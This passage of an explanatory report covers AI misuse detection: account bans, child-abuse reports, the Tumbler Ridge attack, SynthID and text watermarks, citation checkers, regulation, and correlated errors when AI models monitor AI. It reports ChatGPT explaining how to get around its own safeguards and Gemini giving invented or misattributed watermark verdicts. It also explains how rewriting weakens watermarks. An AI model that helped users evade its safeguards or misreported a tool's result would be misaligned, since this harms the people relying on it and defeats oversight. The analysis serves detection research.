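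If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total number of wrongful bans would be about 1.2 million. That is probably far too high, since an innocent person who has lost their work has much more reason to appeal than someone running thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic could get a better estimate by asking independent reviewers to examine a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed.

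The success rate of appeals roughly tripled between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have become better at correcting them. Bans also rose almost eightfold, possibly because of the resellers that create thousands of accounts under false identities.

Calculating a false positive rate for misuse detection would require both the number of wrongful bans and the number of innocent accounts that Anthropic examined. Many of the bans may have nothing to do with harmful content, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban.

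### Child-abuse reports that police cannot use

AI companies also report suspected child abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic sent 15,079.

About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. This method needs no language model and leaves little room for interpretation. Another 13% came from a classifier used to find new abuse images. The classifier's errors matter more because there is no known image to compare with the file.

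Social media companies send far more reports. In February 2026, US investigators testified that Meta's automated child-abuse reports included many "junk" tips. Their complaint was about child-abuse reports in general, including reports of abuse that did not involve AI.

A tip can be useless because the image is innocent, which makes the tip a false positive, or because the image shows real abuse but the report leaves out information that police need to find the person responsible. Leaving out information is not hallucination, because the system has not invented anything. Raising the detector's threshold might reduce the number of innocent images reported, but it would not add the missing information.

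The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations* describes another problem, which occurs even when the detector is right. Unless someone at the company has reviewed the material, US police and NCMEC need a warrant to open it, because the US Constitution restricts government searches. Getting a warrant can take days or weeks, and automated reports often lack the details required for one. The number of reports makes human review difficult. In 2022, NCMEC received 32 million reports, more than 27 million of them from Meta's platforms.

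### The Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people, including children, in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but did not report it.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. They banned it in June 2025 but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a police report.

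TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that the chats described gun violence. About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed them and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson. OpenAI has said that reporting users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

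The automated system had correctly flagged the account, and nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that a hallucination affected the outcome. People decided not to report the account, using a strict rule. Later, OpenAI's system for spotting banned users failed to detect that the attacker had another account. The company found that account only after the attacker's name became public.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, method and time. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. It also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems.

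OpenAI had started working with experts on the criteria "several months" before the letter. O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts the company had already banned. A company that applies a new rule only to new flags can leave a dangerous person unreported even though the rule would now cover them.

A looser rule would also lead companies to report more people who aren't planning attacks. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent messages, and ten belong to people planning attacks. Reporting every account would alert the police to all ten, along with 9,990 people who had no such plans. If a stricter rule selected 100 accounts, including five of the ten, 95 people would face a needless police inquiry and five people planning attacks would go unreported. A better detector could improve this trade-off, but someone would still have to decide how many needless inquiries are acceptable.

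British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. The province claims that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A journalist who obtained some of the attacker's conversations reported that ChatGPT had explained how to get around its own safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

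Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the reviewers should have recognised the danger in June 2025. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the government the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

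## Watermarks and reference checks

Watermark detectors and reference checkers compare an item with something on record, like the hash matching behind most of Anthropic's child-abuse reports. A watermark is a visible or hidden mark that a company places in content when its AI generates it, and a detector can later search for it. A reference checker searches for each source a document cites and flags the ones it can't find. Neither method depends on judging whether something looks fake, which chatbots and many classifiers did badly.

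### How SynthID marks a picture

SynthID is Google's hidden watermark for AI-generated pictures, video, audio and text. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes how it works on pictures. After an image generator makes a picture, a neural network called the encoder changes the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. A second network, the decoder, can later examine any picture and return a score for whether the mark is there, without needing the original picture or the prompt. The mark can also carry a short message, such as a code for the model that made the picture. The version Google offers to other companies fits 136 bits into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

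The decoder is a trained classifier, but its task is easier than that of an ordinary deepfake detector because it looks for a watermark that the encoder added on purpose. An ordinary detector relies on flaws that a generator leaves by accident, which become rarer as generators improve.

Companies can also attach a signed record of a picture's origin to the file, using a standard called C2PA. Gowal and colleagues note that people often strip these records by accident, and anyone can remove them on purpose.

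### Error rates after ordinary editing

Gowal and colleagues tested the version of SynthID for other companies on 10,000 photographs, using 30 common kinds of edit, such as changes to colour, quality and shape. They set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the edits at their strongest. The table shows the share of watermarked photographs that SynthID and three published alternatives detected.

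| Watermark | Edits of random strength | Edits at full strength | Several edits combined, at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID (Google) | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98% |
| WAM (Meta) | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | 89% | 77% | 31% |
| InvisMark (Microsoft) | 70% | 60% | 7% |

These results are far better than any deepfake detector achieved on pictures from social media. However, Google was testing its own product on edits it chose, which imitate everyday use rather than a determined attempt to remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

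One such attack is forgery, in which someone adds a watermark to a genuine photograph to make it look AI-generated. As a defence, Gowal and colleagues suggest also checking the picture against a database of pictures the company's AI has generated. A genuine photograph would have no match in the database.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In 2026, a fake image of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread online while he was largely out of public view. Its SynthID watermark survived screenshots and reposting on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This case doesn't show how often watermarks survive such treatment.

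A false positive rate of 0.1% is low enough for a fact-checker but not for every use. If one in ten of the pictures a fact-checker examines carries a watermark, about 99% of flags will be right. But if a social network scans every picture and only one in 1,000 carries a watermark, about half of the flags will be wrong.

### A watermark made of word choices

Text has no pixels to adjust, so a text watermark has to affect which words the model picks. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) and *BiMark* (2025) both describe a simple scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

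1. Before the model picks a word, a program uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The program raises the scores of all the green words by a fixed amount, so the model picks them more often.
3. The program makes new lists for the next word and repeats the process.

A detector with the key can recreate the lists and count the green words. Someone who writes without the key will use green words only as often as chance predicts. The usual test statistic is:

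z = (G − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

N is the number of words, G is the number of green words, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is the surplus of green words over the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of green words normally varies.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text has 200 words. An unmarked text would have about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, *z* is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains that the count for unmarked text follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 200 coin tosses. The chance that an unmarked text would have 130 or more green words is about 1 in 75,000.

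That is a much lower false positive rate than the makers of AI-writing detectors usually claim. A watermark test with a limit of 130 green words in 200 would wrongly flag about two of Washington State University's nearly 150,000 assignments, compared with the almost 1,500 that the university estimated for its detector. It would wrongly flag about two more for each additional AI company whose key the university checked.

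The formula makes the test look slightly more reliable than it is. It replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve, which puts the chance of 130 or more green words at about 1 in 90,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the test's actual false positive rate was consistently higher than the formula predicted. A detector can avoid this by using the exact binomial probability.

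Short texts are a more serious problem. If 13 words out of 20 are green, the share is 65%, the same as before, but about 13% of unmarked texts would score at least that high. *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the test is also weaker when the model has less choice of words. If a sentence can only sensibly end in "Paris", the model will write "Paris" whether the word is green or red. Computer code and lists of facts are therefore harder to mark than stories. A company can strengthen the mark by favouring green words more heavily, but this makes the writing worse.

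Editing also weakens the watermark. Suppose a student rewrites the 200-word text so that only 100 words still follow the same words as before. About 65 of those will be green, along with about 50 of the other 100, for a total of about 115. A university that kept the limit at 130 would miss the rewritten text, and one that lowered it to 115 would flag about one unmarked text in 50. This is a calculation, not a measured result, but it suggests that the "humanizer" programs that evaded Pangram and GPTZero would probably also remove much of a text watermark.

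Outsiders can also look for a watermark without the key. They give a model many slightly different prompts and check whether its choice of one word shifts as it would under green and red lists. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) warns that the test works only if the model is uncertain about that word, and that some ordinary preferences for a word look the same as a watermark. An outside audit could therefore report a watermark where there is none.

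### What a missing mark means

A watermark test can find only marks that a company has added and the detector can read. If it finds none, the picture may be genuine, or it may come from a generator that adds no mark or a different one. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was using SynthID for ChatGPT's pictures, but Gemini could recognise only content from Google's tools. Users had to check for ChatGPT's marks on a separate OpenAI website (Schenk, 2026, *Warning*).

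A missing watermark is stronger evidence that a picture is real when more fakes carry watermarks. Suppose a fact-checker receives 1,000 pictures, of which 250 are fake. The table assumes that the detector finds every watermark and produces no false positives.

| Share of fakes with a readable mark | Fakes caught | Pictures with no mark | Share of those that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 225 | 775 | 3% |
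| 50% | 125 | 875 | 14% |
| 10% | 25 | 975 | 23% |

In the last row, a "no mark found" result lowers the chance that a picture is fake only from 25% to 23%, even though the detector never makes a mistake. The most harmful fakes are probably the least likely to carry a watermark, because anyone who plans to deceive people has a reason to choose a generator that doesn't add one.

SynthID marks pictures edited with AI as well as pictures created by AI. A real photograph could therefore carry the same kind of mark as a wholly invented scene if someone used AI to remove a lamp post from it.

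### Chatbots that report a detector's result

For a long time, most people could use Google's detector only through a chatbot. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* tells users to upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether Google AI made it. Gemini then has to run the detector on the right file and report the result correctly. If it fails at either step, the user gets a wrong answer however good the detector is.

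The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) documents one such case. In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. Reporters asked Gemini three times whether SynthID found a mark in the White House picture:

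- The first time, Gemini replied that Google's AI had probably generated or altered the picture, and cited "technical markers" in the file. The Intercept published a story based on this answer.
- The second time, Gemini did not mention SynthID. It called the picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic.
- The third time, Gemini replied that SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google AI, but that other AI tools might have been used.

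The second answer is a hallucination. The White House did not dispute that it had altered the picture, and Levy Armstrong is crying in it. Gemini's description fits the other version, so it may have been describing the wrong file. It also gave a verdict without any sign that it had run the test the reporters asked for.

The first and third answers contradict each other, and nobody outside Google can tell which was right. Either the detector gave different results for the same picture or Gemini misreported one of them. If the picture never had a watermark, Gemini invented the "technical markers" in its first answer, and a news story published them. Google told The Intercept that its staff could not reproduce the first answer, but it did not explain the discrepancy. The reporters had not saved the exact wording of their first question, which made the problem harder to trace.

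Schenk, a co-founder of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, found a fault in Gemini's watermark check that anyone could reproduce. He made a picture and a video with Gemini, then photographed and filmed a person himself. He uploaded each of the four files in a separate chat and asked Gemini whether the file had a SynthID watermark. When he uploaded a second file in the same chat and asked again, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file every time. As a result, it reported watermarks in genuine files and missed them in AI-generated ones.

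After each question, Gemini displayed a message that it was connecting to a verification tool. Schenk suggests that the mix-up happened somewhere between calling the detector and returning the result. The cause may have been ordinary software and not the language model, but either way a user would have seen a confident statement about a file that no test result supported. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault, and Schenk's tests appeared to confirm this.

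Before the fix, Schenk advised people to start a new chat for each file. A more reliable solution is for the software to show the detector's result next to the file name, without asking a chatbot to put it into words. Google opened a separate SynthID website to the public on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The website also covers content from some other companies, including OpenAI. Apple's models were due to follow "soon", according to Romero (2026) in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*.

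The detector can make errors even without the chatbot. Two weeks after the launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector, which suggests that at least some of the labels were wrong. Five images are too few to estimate a false positive rate, but they are a reason to ask for other evidence before accusing a politician of posting a fake.

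### Searching for references that do not exist

Reference checkers look for invented sources, a common kind of hallucination. A checker first splits each citation into parts such as author, title, publisher and year. It then searches for a matching work and compares the details. It flags the citation if it finds no match or only a poor one.

GPTZero, which also sells an AI-writing detector, has used its Hallucination Check tool on papers from leading AI conferences. In January 2026, it reported more than 100 invented citations in papers that NeurIPS had accepted (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). This is a very small share of the total, since NeurIPS accepts thousands of papers, each usually with dozens of references, but it shows that invented sources can get past expert reviewers.

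On 12 June 2026, GPTZero published *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation of a report by the consulting firm KPMG on how companies use AI. It lists all 45 citations in the report, with a verdict on whether each accurately identifies a real source. For 33 of them, GPTZero's staff also judged whether the best matching source supported KPMG's claim. The table combines both sets of judgments.

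| Verdict on the citation | Number | Source supports claim | Partly supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Too vague to tell | 12 | – | – | – |

Only five citations were accurate, but GPTZero found a probable real source for each of the 16 it called hallucinations. For example, one citation was to "Laura: In-Car Experience with ChatGPT" by the carmaker Škoda, which has published an article about its voice assistant Laura and ChatGPT under a different title. GPTZero counts such altered citations as hallucinations. That is defensible because the title is false, but a reader who hears of 16 hallucinated citations may think the sources were invented from nothing.

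The table also suggests that an accurate citation is poor evidence that the source supports the claim. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported what KPMG wrote, compared with six of the 16 hallucinations. The numbers are small, but they fit Fan and colleagues' finding that a model can cite a real source and misstate its contents. The KPMG report seems to cite a 2019 press release by a Japanese railway as evidence that the railway uses AI agents. The press release exists but does not mention AI. A tool that only checks whether sources exist would miss this error.

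The Financial Times confirmed the errors, and the organisations named in the case studies disputed KPMG's claims about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*. It is less certain that AI caused the errors. GPTZero suspects an AI referencing tool, because the same mistakes recur throughout the list and people do not usually paraphrase titles so consistently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. A false reference shows that nobody checked it, but it does not prove that AI produced it, because people also misremember titles or make them up.

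### Real references that a checker flags

GPTZero's investigations count the errors its tool found, so they can't show how often it flags sound references. The KPMG case gives a hint. The tool marked most of the 45 citations (at least 23) as possible hallucinations, while GPTZero's staff used a stricter definition and counted 16. At least seven flagged citations were therefore not hallucinations by the staff's definition.

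A checker can also flag an accurate citation because its index lacks the source. This is most likely for old books, theses, works in less common languages and web pages that have moved. If a checker failed to find 2% of real sources, an honest author with 60 references would have about a 70% chance of at least one false flag, so rejecting every flagged paper would mean rejecting most honest papers of that length.

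The best error figure is the 97% agreement with human checkers that Fan and colleagues reported for their own tool, not GPTZero's. It comes from a small sample and does not separate real sources that the tool flagged from false ones that it missed.

False flags from reference checkers do less damage than those from essay detectors because they are easier to settle. An author can respond with a link to the source or a scan of its title page, while a student with a high AI-writing score has no comparable evidence to show. A reference checker is therefore useful even with a fairly high false positive rate, as long as someone looks for the source before acting on a flag.

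### What California requires

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Morgan Lewis (2026), it required companies whose generative AI had more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in pictures, video and audio, and to offer the public a free AI detection tool. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that some of those tools were missing two weeks later.

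California changed the law on 30 September 2026 through SB 1000, which took effect immediately. The law now covers generative AI systems of any size that are open to the public in the state, with a few exemptions. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that it also renames the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate, because the tool only has to show whether the company's own system created or altered the content. A company may also send users to another company's tool that can read its marks.

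The section on the tool sets no maximum error rate, so a company could comply with a detector that makes frequent mistakes, as long as the tool lets people assess content and has the required features. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), the company must also collect users' feedback on how well the tool works and use relevant feedback when trying to improve it. The requirements for the hidden mark are stricter, since it must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible.

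In an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), the senator who wrote SB 1000 acknowledged that some marks do not survive file compression or conversion. He also objected that visible labels imply that unlabeled content is authentic. SB 1000 removed the duty to offer users a visible label, though a "no mark found" message from a verification tool could create the same impression.

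None of these duties apply to text, so the law does not help a Californian university find out who wrote an essay.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act does cover text. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text to comply.

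The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies meet the duty. Companies that sign it agree to combine digitally signed metadata with hidden watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Using both helps because a screenshot removes the metadata but may leave the watermark. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that it will become an important reference point for showing compliance.

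Article 50 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires marking methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, but sets no numerical thresholds. To apply this standard to text, a regulator would have to decide how long a passage must be, how much editing the mark must survive, and how many human-written texts a detector may wrongly flag.

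## The dispute over using AI against AI misuse

Watermarks and reference checks help only when there is a mark or a source to find. Otherwise someone has to judge the video, essay or request itself, and people disagree about how much of that work AI should do. The dispute is partly over values, such as who should be responsible for a wrong accusation, and partly over factual claims about error rates, which several recent experiments have tested.

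### The case for using AI

"We should fight fire with fire," says Jevin West, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, in Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*. West and colleagues use language models to track groups of posts that spread the same misleading story and to summarise that story, so that fact-checkers can answer it once instead of replying to every post.

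Supporters mainly point to volume. People shared an estimated 8 million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023, according to the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*. Alicia Mullery of the research firm Gartner says that in business, "AI can make mistakes faster than we humans can catch them", quoted in Barry's *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?* (2025).

*Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, from the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes what can happen when human review falls behind. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings in Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views and six users reported it, but neither Meta nor its outside fact-checkers reviewed it.

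The volume of material is a good reason to have software screen it first, but it does not show that the software is accurate or should make the final decision. It is also not a reason to prefer language models in particular, since hash matching and watermark checks are automatic too.

Supporters also argue that checking an answer can be easier than producing one, and that detectors improve as models do. The experiments on invented facts partly support the first claim. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for the second in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. In June 2026 they asked 14 models to sort 198 portraits into real photographs and AI images, and about four weeks later they repeated the test with five newer models. The best score rose from 87.1% to 92.8%. But the fakes were the same both times and dated from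 July 2025, so the test doesn't show whether detectors are keeping up with new image generators.

### The case against

*'Fighting fire with fire'* (Verspoor, 2024), a commentary in *Nature*, applies the same slogan to semantic entropy, the method that compares a model's repeated answers to a question. One model gives the answers, a second groups them by meaning, and a third evaluates how well the method works. Verspoor wrote that using one language model to evaluate a method based on another "does seem circular, and might be biased", according to Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*.

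This objection concerns only how researchers measured the method's success. They can answer it by having people check a sample of the results, as Fan and colleagues did with their citation checker.

*AI managing AI that is monitoring AI*, a 2024 Computerworld article, argues against using AI to monitor AI because pairing one unreliable system with another raises the error rate, contrary to what some people expect.

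Others worry that the two systems will make the same mistakes. Paul McDonagh-Smith of MIT Sloan told Barry that models with similar training data could become "an echo chamber, machines confidently agreeing on the same mistake". The consultant Patrizia Bertini said of companies that rely on a second model for oversight, "We are building fragility." SecurityWeek's *Can We Trust AI?* also warns that a second model may share the first one's training data, and suggests that checking the source can be more reliable. It still concludes that "we cannot afford not to use it".

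Sceptics also say that people trust AI more than they should. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people may stop checking AI answers if the answers are right often enough. Markus Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism-detection tools, criticises AI-writing detectors for a different reason. In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026), he writes that such software "can produce a number, but it cannot explain what it found".

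The objection that generators adapt has the most direct evidence. The humanizer that Karr and colleagues tested got nearly all the AI-written abstracts past two commercial detectors. Eliminating hallucination in detectors would not solve this problem.

### AI for sorting and people for decisions

Many researchers want AI to flag suspicious material and people to decide what to do about it. "We cannot just rely only on the AI," Thanh Thi Nguyen of the University of the Sunshine Coast told Gavi. The European project AI4Trust uses a language model to look for 42 common features of disinformation, such as references to secret conspirators. Its results matched those of human fact-checkers 70% of the time. Georgios Petasis, who led that part of the project, considers this good enough to suggest claims for journalists to investigate, which requires much less accuracy than deciding whether a claim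 is false.

The Nigerian fact-checking chatbot Dubawa divides the work in a similar way. If it finds no reliable article about a claim, it tells the user that there is insufficient evidence, and journalists can investigate.

Gartner recommends that an employee oversee one AI model as it reviews the work of another. One reason to involve a person is accountability. Ann Skeet, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Barry that a person and their company will ultimately bear responsibility when an AI system fails. That argument would still apply even if AI were more accurate than people.

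Official bodies mostly took a middle position in 2026. In February, the UK government announced a framework for testing deepfake detectors against real threats such as fraud and sexual abuse, to find where the detectors fail. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that "detection is only part of the solution", and pointed to new laws against making intimate images of people without their consent.

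In March, the Oversight Board asked Meta to invest in stronger detection tools, but also to record where content came from and give fact-checkers enough resources. It wanted automated systems to send more material for labelling. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) notes that EU law also requires clear labels on deepfakes from August, which puts a duty to disclose on the people who use AI.

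England's Office for Students and the charity Advance HE published research in November that drew on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. According to Goldbach, the research found that students could use AI to complete many assessments to a high standard with little engagement. Better detectors would not fix assessments that don't test what students know.

### Whether combining detectors multiplies error

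The Computerworld claim is easy to test with arithmetic, using two hypothetical detectors that each catch 95% of misuse and have a 1% false positive rate. The first case assumes that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely.

If both detectors must flag an item, the false positive rate is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, and the detection rate is 95% × 95%, or about 90%. If one flag is enough, the pair misses only the 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, of misuse that both detectors miss, so the detection rate is 99.75%. But the false positive rate rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%, because a legitimate item gets through only if both detectors clear it.

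Now suppose the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms and half of its misses. The table applies each case to the earlier example of a million messages, of which 1,000 are misuse.

| Rule | Errors | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | – | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Both must flag | Independent | 90.25% | 0.01% | about 903 | about 100 | 90% |
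| Either may flag | Independent | 99.75% | 1.99% | about 998 | about 19,880 | 5% |
| Both must flag | Half shared | 92.5% | 0.5% | 925 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Either may flag | Half shared | 97.5% | 1.5% | 975 | 14,985 | 6% |

Requiring both detectors to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses, and accepting a flag from either does the reverse. Neither rule makes both kinds of error worse, so the Computerworld claim is wrong as a general rule about pairs of detectors.

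Errors compound in some chains of systems. If one program transcribes a conversation and a second judges the transcript without access to the recording, the first program's errors will usually carry over into the second's judgment. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, both steps will be right only about 90% of the time.

The table better supports the echo chamber argument. If the detectors' errors are independent, agreement between them raises precision from 9% to 90%. If they share half their errors, precision rises only to 16%. Each detector is still as accurate as before, so a company that tested them separately would not notice the difference.

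### How often language models make the same mistakes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two checkers accept, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. In the paper's example, one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. Both are wrong on 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, but on as much as 5% if the weaker checker shares all of the better one's errors. The same formula works for false alarms.

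Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers graded other models using one model's answers, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

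The Apple researcher Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of judges gains from its size. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

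With *k* = 9 judges, the result is about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise it above 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

If two detectors each had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were correlated at 0.39, requiring them to agree would lower the rate to about 0.4%, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. This is only an illustration, because Kohli's judges erred about a third of the time on sentences that people also disagree about, and correlations may differ for misuse.

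In one study, using models from different families did little to prevent them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple programs that read each model's internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both kinds of pair accepted the same false claim about equally often (8.9% against 9.8% of cases). With another kind of program, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. A second company's model may still be a better check than asking the same model again, but this comparison did not cover that question.

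Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that a whole panel fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that, on open-ended questions, all the models were wrong together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as estimated from pairwise correlations. On multiple-choice questions, they almost never all failed together. Detection is usually a choice between two labels, so it may be closer to the multiple-choice case.

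Some shared errors can be found without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Once the models' tendency to say yes was removed, such contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. Someone checking a video could similarly ask a model both "Is this genuine?" and "Is this fake?" and distrust it if it says yes to both. This check would not catch a model that consistently calls a fake genuine.

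Trained classifiers may share fewer false alarms. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran two very different AI-writing detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when AI-written pages were rare. One, a free version of Pangram, learned from labelled examples, and the other, Binoculars, measures how predictable the words are. The two detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. Counting a page as AI-written only if both flagged it would have given a false positive rate of about 0.3%.

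The detectors' misses overlapped. The correlation between them was 0.27 on a standard set of AI-written texts, and 0.43 between the free and commercial versions of Pangram. Even so, the commercial version caught nearly two-thirds of the texts that the free one missed.

Visokay and colleagues also ran the commercial version on 20,100 of the older pages, and it flagged only two. The free version flagged 1,593, but neither of those two. Although the test used web pages rather than student essays, it is good evidence that two detectors can raise false alarms independently. The echo chamber argument is therefore much stronger against panels of chatbots than against classifiers that work in different ways.

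### What happens when a person reviews the verdict

A human reviewer can act as a second detector that must agree with the first. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which used the same portraits, 1,667 adults recognised 84.7% of the AI images and wrongly called 14.3% of the real photographs AI. If people with these error rates reviewed the flags from the single detector in the table, and their errors were independent of the detector's, they would uphold about 805 of the 950 correct flags and 1,429 of the 9,990 false alarms. Precision would rise from 9% to 36%, so nearly two-thirds of the confirmed flags would still be wrong.

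This calculation assumes that reviewers judge independently, but they often see the AI's verdict first and may rely on it too much, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Sekwenz and colleagues also found that people often accepted a wrong suggestion about which law a post broke.

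Automation bias may be weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to take care. A tired moderator with thousands of flags to clear might behave more like the online workers, though the survey did not test this.

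People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to spot lies with a model's help. The better model had an AUROC of 0.90 alone, but people who saw its predictions reached only 0.76. With a model that was barely better than guessing, they reached 0.57, close to the model's own score.

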